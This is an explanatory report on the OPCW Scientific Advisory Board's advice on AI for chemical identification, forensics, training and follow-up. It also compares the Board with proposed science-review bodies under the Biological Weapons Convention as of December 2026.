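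AI can help by predicting a molecule's spectrum from its structure. Newer models do this far faster than traditional quantum-chemical calculations, so a laboratory could fill a library with predicted spectra for substances that nobody has measured. Other models propose structures that might explain a measured spectrum. This is harder because different molecules can produce similar spectra. The two methods work well together. One model proposes candidate structures, another predicts their spectra, and chemists check which prediction best fits the measurement. A close fit gives the chemists a lead to follow up but is not enough to identify the substance.

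Combining different kinds of sensor can also reduce false alarms. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm in 5% of harmless readings. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm at the same time in only 0.25% of harmless readings (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000 instead of 500. But requiring both sensors to respond also means missing more real releases. If each sensor detects 90% of releases, both will respond to only 81%, again assuming independence. And if damp air causes errors in both sensors, those errors are not independent and the benefit shrinks. More sophisticated systems weigh the evidence from each sensor instead of requiring both to respond, and some adjust the weights for humidity or temperature. The European Union's EU-SENSE project, for example, combined fixed and mobile sensors to estimate the probability of a threat.

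Recommendation 9 is that the Secretariat should evaluate such models for analysing spectra, combining sensors, and monitoring from uncrewed vehicles, and should develop its own where necessary.

### Laboratory scores and real samples

Some of the published results are impressive. The group cites work by Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018) in which software predicted the results of nine toxicity tests with an average balanced accuracy of 87%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals that the software flags and the share of harmless ones that it clears.) Repeated animal tests agreed with each other only 81% of the time. In another study, a system that combined gas sensors with thermal images classified every test fire correctly and did not classify e-cigarettes as fires.

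This evidence does not show that AI can identify a chemical weapon in an OPCW sample. Predicting whether a chemical is toxic is a different task from identifying it, and the chemicals in fires and e-cigarettes are very different from nerve agents. Even if a model identified chemicals accurately in a test, the result would apply only to the kinds of chemical, instrument and sample tested. Samples from a suspected attack may contain traces of the agent mixed with its breakdown products and whatever else was in the soil or on the clothing. The group warned that instrument noise and overlapping signals make general-purpose models unsuitable for chemical spectra. It also warned that someone might try to deceive an AI detector, which an ordinary accuracy test would not measure.

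Mistakes also have different consequences, because an OPCW finding may become evidence against a government. The method used has to withstand challenges from hostile experts. The group therefore wants designated laboratories to help check AI models against reference standards, and it wants any AI-assisted method to meet the OPCW's strict performance criteria.

Predicted spectra are wanted mainly for new agents, but there may be no reference sample of a new agent to check the prediction against. Researchers could partly test a model by leaving known agents out of its training data and seeing how well it predicts their spectra. Good results would be encouraging, though the model could still fail on a molecule very different from those it was trained on.

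### The AI Research Challenge

In 2024 the OPCW invited scientists in member states to propose uses of AI, and offered four one-year research contracts worth up to €65,000 each. Board members and Secretariat staff judged the proposals. According to the OPCW page on the competition, one requirement was that it be "plausible" that the idea might be usable in future. *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025) reports that the European Union and the United Kingdom provided the money, and that the OPCW introduced the four winners at an Executive Council side event.

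Two of the projects were largely about forensics. The Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research (TNO) proposed *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), which would also extract clues to where a substance came from. *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, aimed to find distinctive signatures in mass spectrometry data so that investigators could compare samples of chemical warfare agents. Open data make the work easier for others to check, but public data on these agents are scarce.

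The Korea Military Academy's project was *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025). Organophosphorus compounds include many nerve agents, and vapour pressure indicates how readily a substance evaporates, which affects what protection inspectors need. Keunhong Jeong, who took part in the project, is also a member of the Board. This is a good reason to have outsiders evaluate the results, though it does not mean he judged his own team's proposal. The University of Alberta's project, *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), aimed to produce a reference library for recognising known and unknown agents. Such a library would need the same protection against leaks as the catalogue of possible threats in recommendation 14.

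The teams were due to finish by the end of 2025, but the AI group's report of March 2026 refers to what the Challenge "will provide" and gives no findings from it. The group's case for using AI in identification therefore does not rest on these projects. In OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), the Secretariat predicted that the completed projects would demonstrate the "technical feasibility" of using AI in its work. That depends on the projects succeeding, and even if they do, a feasible tool may be years away from use in an investigation.

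### Tracing where a chemical came from

Once investigators know what a chemical is, they may want to know how it was made, what it was made from, and whether it matches a sample from another attack. A separate working group of the Board studied these questions for two years. Its report, OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), appeared in April with 19 recommendations. The group treated chemical evidence as one part of a wider investigation, because a match between two samples does not by itself identify who used them. Designated laboratories would still identify the chemical itself using existing methods, according to the group's earlier discussions, recorded in OPCW (2024).

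One of the group's four subgroups studied AI, including whether methods from metabolomics, the large-scale study of small molecules in living things, could work in chemical weapons investigations. Metabolomics has large datasets, but chemical weapons investigators have few incidents to learn from and limited reference data, and states may be unwilling to share what they know.

Suppose a pattern of impurities appears in 90% of comparisons between samples from the same batch, and in 3% of comparisons between samples from different batches. The pattern is then 30 times as likely when two samples share a batch as when they don't, a figure forensic scientists call the likelihood ratio. But if the 3% comes from only a few dozen comparisons, the true figure could easily be 1% or 10%, which would make the ratio 90 or 9, and a better algorithm cannot remove that uncertainty without more data.

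The group discussed a shared forensic database with rules on data quality and anonymity, though anonymity may be hard to achieve with so few incidents and laboratories. The group also recommended more practice exercises. An earlier attempt to add an optional forensic sample to the OPCW's proficiency tests had attracted few laboratories, so the group suggested a realistic scenario, specific questions and more time. Such exercises would also be a good place to compare AI tools with human analysts, because the organisers know the right answers.

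### Training, staff and help for states

Several recommendations concern the people who would use these systems. The AI group wants inspectors to train with virtual and augmented reality (recommendation 11) and AI simulations of chemical plants and incidents (recommendation 12). Trainees could safely repeat dangerous scenarios, but headsets can cause nausea and cannot reproduce the heat, weight and fear of a real mission, so the group would keep practical training, including work with real agents. It also recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers (recommendation 10) and would train five to ten of the OPCW's existing specialists to oversee AI. For States Parties, the group proposes a programme on managing data, recognising misuse and using AI safely (recommendation 15), and would pair countries that have advanced AI skills with those still developing them (recommendation 16).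 Pairing has a sound basis in the OPCW's laboratory assistance programme, which dates from 2002. Workshops are easier to organise, and attendance shows that governments are interested, but it does not show that they can run or check an AI system afterwards. The OPCW's annual Seoul workshop focused on AI for the first time in 2026, as Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) reports, and China hosted another workshop in Hangzhou that September, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

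### Testing whether the tools are ready

For declarations, the group proposes starting with a pilot on a limited set of documents, under close human supervision, and expanding it as confidence grows. It also suggests testing the software on documents with known contents and setting an error rate that would trigger a review. This could show how many mistakes remain after review and whether the whole process is quicker than typing. The pilot should include handwriting, bad scans and all six languages, because a trial on tidy electronic forms would leave out the documents that cause the most problems.

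The IAEA's experience is most useful for planning such a pilot, because it can help the OPCW judge what staff, training data and initial investment it needs. The OPCW will still have to measure its own error rates. Laboratory studies can help it choose which identification tools to try. Designated laboratories should test each tool on realistic samples whose contents the analysts do not know before investigators rely on it.

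The declarations system could probably be ready much sooner than one for unknown chemicals, because staff can check its output against the original page. With an unknown chemical, they may have nothing to check the result against until a laboratory obtains a reference sample.

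## What the Board's advice has changed, and its use as a model for biological weapons

The Board can only advise, so it has an effect only through decisions by the Director-General or the States Parties. A recommendation that came before a decision may have prompted it, or may have matched what governments already intended to do. The dates help to distinguish these possibilities but are rarely conclusive.

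### Advice that the OPCW followed

Education is the clearest case. According to the OPCW list of the Board's documents, a temporary working group issued its report on promoting "a culture of responsible chemistry" in November 2014. About a year later, the Conference created a permanent Advisory Board on Education and Outreach. *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), an anonymous online account, says that the group's work led to the new body. That work was probably not the only influence, because Germany was also promoting ethical guidelines for chemists, which came out in October 2015. The education board was still active in May 2024, when the Scientific Advisory Board's agenda included an update on its work (OPCW, 2024). This is good evidence that the advice changed the institution, though not that chemists now behave differently.

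The Board's advice on biomedical samples also took effect, but much more slowly. The official tests of laboratories began in 2016, fourteen years after the Board had first left the question open. The OPCW invited nominations for the twelfth test in October 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of its papers, *OPCW institutional documents*. The Director-General's 2008 response is good evidence of the link between the Board's advice and the tests. The 2013 sarin attack in Ghouta, Syria, also contributed. United Nations inspectors collected blood and urine from survivors, which made the need for qualified laboratories obvious.

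The AI working group was formed faster, within eight months of the Board's recommendation in May 2024. But the Director-General had held his own expert meeting on AI a month before the recommendation, so it gave him formal grounds to set up a group he was likely to set up anyway.

### Advice that came first

It is harder to trace a result to the Board's advice on chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than a hundred hostages died. The Board's 2012 point that doses cannot be controlled applies directly to such methods. In December 2021 the Conference decided that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement, one of the purposes for which the Convention permits toxic chemicals.

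The decision agrees with the Board's scientific advice but came nine years after it. Australia and other governments had campaigned for the decision since 2014. In 2018 the Board declared the technical discussion exhausted, but the political dispute continued for three more years, until the Conference settled it by a vote, with Russia among the opponents. The Board probably made the campaign easier by removing one possible reason for delay, but saying that it caused the decision would overstate its role.

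### Novichok agents and the Salisbury attack

The Board's best-known miss is its statement, in an October 2012 report, that it had too little information to assess Novichok nerve agents, which a former Soviet scientist had described in print. People often misdate the statement to 2013, the year of the Review Conference for which the Board wrote the report.

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after exposure to the agent in nearby Amesbury. On 2 May 2018, the Director-General asked States Parties for information on new types of nerve agent. In November 2019, the Conference added Novichok agents and some other chemicals to Schedule 1, following a joint proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands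 and a separate one from Russia. These were the first additions to the Schedules since the Convention took effect.

The attack clearly drove this change. In its 2018 review, the Board suggested that examining the Schedules might be worthwhile, but it settled its recommendations at a session on 19–23 March, two weeks after the poisoning. Members may have had the idea earlier, but the suggestion cannot count as a warning that governments ignored.

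In 2012 the Board could hardly have guessed without damaging its credibility, but a reader could easily take "insufficient information" as reassurance. The Board could have added what kind of information it lacked and who was likely to hold it, as it did in 2023 for the new Schedule 1 entries. The case matters for AI too, since the most useful evidence about misuse may be held by companies and intelligence services that do not publish it.

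### What became of the AI recommendations

The AI working group's report appeared on the OPCW website on 3 March 2026. A week later, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias told governments that the Board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. He wanted States Parties to have it in the meantime as a basis for discussion.

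The first reactions were positive. Attas (2026), speaking for the European Union and 13 other countries in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the work on AI's risks and opportunities. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies. Germany went further in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (Korczynski, 2026), which called the 16 recommendations "well-balanced", asked the Secretariat for concrete steps, and welcomed two new posts for advisers on AI and biochemistry.

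Germany welcomed the two posts only eight days after the report came out, too soon for an international organisation to have created them in response. The group's meetings during 2025 may have helped to make the case for them, but more likely the same interest in AI led to both the posts and the group.

The Board's next session was due on 5–8 May 2026. It is unclear whether the Board adopted the report there or whether the Director-General endorsed it. He normally replies to the Board within a few months. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) came a little over two months after the Board's report, and at that pace a reply would have appeared by about July. The Sussex Harvard catalogue for mid-September to early November 2026 lists neither a session report nor a response, but either could have come out earlier.

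By October Sabrina Dallafior had succeeded Arias, so acting on the advice he commissioned now falls to her. The OPCW has continued its AI workshops, including the one in China that September, but workshops cost little and don't commit anyone to further action. A budget for the trial of AI on declarations, or a published test of its error rate, would be stronger evidence of follow-up, but neither seems to have appeared by early December.

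In September 2014, the OPCW issued a status report on its follow-up to the science recommendations made to the third Review Conference. A similar list for the AI report, showing who is responsible for each recommendation and the deadline, would let outsiders see which ones had stalled.

### Criticisms of the Board

Critics complain that the Board has no power to make decisions. When States Parties rejected its advice on the salts of scheduled chemicals, it could only repeat the advice. The usual reply is that if the Board's conclusions were binding, governments would fight much harder over who sat on it and what it could say. This seems right, but it is an argument for making governments explain why they reject advice, which they do not currently have to do.

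The Board is also slow. The AI group's report was published 21 months after the Board recommended creating the group. The UK AI Security Institute found that capabilities in some areas were doubling every eight months, and at that rate they would have grown about sixfold over those 21 months. Annual sessions and temporary groups fill some of the gap between five-yearly reviews, and Arias released the report before its adoption, which made it available a few months sooner. A short yearly update on a few agreed measurements would help more. It could cover, for example, whether anyone had run a laboratory trial of AI assistance since the last update.

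Funding is also a problem. The regular budget covers only one Board meeting a year, so the Secretariat appealed for voluntary contributions to the Board's trust fund at least five times between January 2015 and January 2022. These contributions have let the Board do far more than its budget allows. But donors can favour the subjects they care about, and a programme that depends on yearly appeals is hard to plan. The disclosure rules for members cover personal conflicts of interest but not the choice of subjects.

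The criticism that the Board knows too little outside chemistry is now weaker, because temporary groups bring in outsiders, and the AI group included people from technology companies. The new advisers should help the Secretariat use what these groups produce. But they cannot replace a Board that understands AI, because the Board must review each group's report, and a panel with few AI specialists would struggle to spot a weak argument about AI.

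Political division may be the most serious difficulty, and the one the Board can do least about. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Daxue, a senior Chinese diplomat, complained at the Conference in November 2025 of "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" and of more frequent votes. Western governments would answer that they call votes because some states block consensus on the use of chemical weapons. The Board's own consensus rule partly protects its reports from these disputes, but it also gives any member who dislikes a sentence considerable leverage over the wording. AI has so far been less divisive than most subjects at the OPCW, with China hosting one of the working group's three meetings.

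### Where chemistry meets biology

The Board's work already overlaps with the subject matter of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans biological and toxin weapons and has no inspection body. The overlap has grown because chemistry and biology are merging, a trend known as convergence. Manufacturers increasingly use microbes and enzymes to make chemicals, and chemists can build molecules that once came only from living things.

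A temporary working group studied what this meant for the Chemical Weapons Convention and reported in June 2014. It followed developments in both directions to judge whether they created new risks or left gaps in verification. Like the Board in 2012, it worried less about biological routes to the classic agents than about toxins and bioregulators, which new production methods could make easier to obtain. It also saw benefits, such as better medical treatments and detectors, and wanted closer contact between experts on the two treaties.

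Toxins, which are poisonous chemicals made by living things, fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, whatever its origin, and the biological treaty covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Ricin and saxitoxin, for example, are listed in Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty and are also banned by the biological one.

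In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog and later made in laboratories. Arias replied that the source made no legal difference. Using the toxin to kill would count as using a chemical weapon, and the OPCW statement adds that states could also take the matter up under the Biological Weapons Convention. However, the OPCW has inspectors, designated laboratories and a scientific board, while the biological treaty has only a support unit with a handful of staff.

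### Designs for a biological science body

In 2022 the States Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. They also proposed a permanent mechanism for reviewing science, and asked the group to recommend how that mechanism should work. The options are a small panel like the OPCW's Board, an open-ended group to which every state can send experts, or a hybrid of the two. The negotiators' 2026 draft is a hybrid that combines a Review Group with a smaller Reporting Committee and allows temporary working groups.

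| | OPCW Board | Small panel | Open-ended group | Hybrid draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 25 experts, chosen by the Director-General from government nominees | A limited number of experts; someone must choose them | Experts from any state that wants to take part | A broad Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee |
| Independence | Members serve as individuals | Potentially high, depending on how states select members | Low if experts speak for their governments | Experts serve as individuals |
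| Who sets the questions | The Director-General, with some freedom for the Board | States or the panel itself | States | The Review Group, within terms that states agree |
| Staff support | The OPCW Secretariat | The treaty's small support unit, unless states pay for more | The same unit, with more people to serve | The same unit, serving several bodies |

The most important difference from the OPCW is that the biological treaty has no Director-General. At the OPCW, the Director-General picks the Board's members, asks it questions and responds to its advice. Under the biological treaty, even an exact copy of the Board would need states to do those jobs collectively. This makes a small panel harder to set up than it sounds, and partly explains the appeal of a hybrid.

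The hybrid has its own weak point in the step between the experts and the states. If every government must approve a scientific finding before publication, one government can suppress it. The OPCW avoids this with its rule that states receive a temporary group's text unaltered, and that rule would be worth copying whichever design is chosen.

### The Trieste simulation

In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought together 38 experts from 32 countries in Trieste, Italy, to try out a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. Their test topic was AI. The exercise showed that a varied group of specialists could discuss a difficult subject in an orderly way and produce advice.

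That is useful to know because some diplomats doubted that a body with members from so many regions could work efficiently. But the exercise avoided most of the difficulties of the real task. A scientific network convened the experts, so governments did not have to negotiate over nominations. No state stood to lose anything from the conclusions, and no diplomats had to approve them. AI was also a fairly easy topic politically. A question about an alleged attack or a country's military laboratories would have tested the group's independence much harder. Nobody ran the same exercise with an open-ended group, so the Trieste exercise cannot show that one design works better than another.

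### Should the Biological Weapons Convention copy the Board?

The strongest argument for giving the Biological Weapons Convention a similar board is that it has no comparable body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group on 7 December 2026 that the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science and any means of verifying compliance, while AI and biotechnology make the means of developing biological weapons easier to acquire, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had raised a similar concern in August, citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also argues in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the treaty's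 future depends on keeping pace with biology.

The Board's rules are a tested model for a scientific advisory body on biological weapons. The Board has kept working through almost three decades of disputes between OPCW member states. Negotiators in that field have already borrowed some of its features, such as groups set up for a fixed period and experts who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

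One argument against copying the Board closely is fairness. A panel of 25 leaves most countries without a member, and poorer states suspect that scientists from rich ones would dominate. In August 2026 Niger proposed that the choice of experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation", and many delegations agreed. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, only the United States opposed settling the text on this basis. Many developing countries also want a second mechanism, for international cooperation, to advance alongside the scientific one. Negotiators have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other.

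A biological panel's advice would also be harder to put into practice. The OPCW's Board advises an organisation that can act on its advice, for example by changing a laboratory test or retraining inspectors, but a biological panel would often be advising governments that have agreed on no common system to improve. The panel's subject would also be wider. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, that measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. Twenty-five people could hardly cover all of that in depth, so temporary groups would have to do much of the work.

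The Review Group would give every state a hearing, which is fair, but fairness is a poor reason to let every state edit the scientific advice. The practical objection is a reason for modest expectations at first, but a body that could explain new developments in plain terms would still help diplomats who have no scientific staff.

### The negotiations in December 2026

Delegations made progress on the scientific mechanism at the August session. They had disagreed about whether its reports should go to states every year or only to the Review Conference, held every five years, and settled on annual reports with a compilation for the Conference. They also agreed on wording for the temporary groups and on how to fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee. They did not decide what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Some delegates thought the rule against this would be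 ineffective without a penalty, while Guthrie, who has served on such committees, considers the risk to an expert's reputation a serious deterrent.

By the end of that session, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the working group's whole draft report, either formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates the progress, because the whole text remains provisional until states accept it by consensus, and the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting of States Parties. In August, some delegations also reopened wording they had already accepted informally. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also resisted several passages, including one on funding from donors outside the treaty.

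The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December and was due to end on the 11th. Any agreement would go to the Review Conference in 2027. Meyer had warned that if the text only started another process, states might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to put it into effect. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but said that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".
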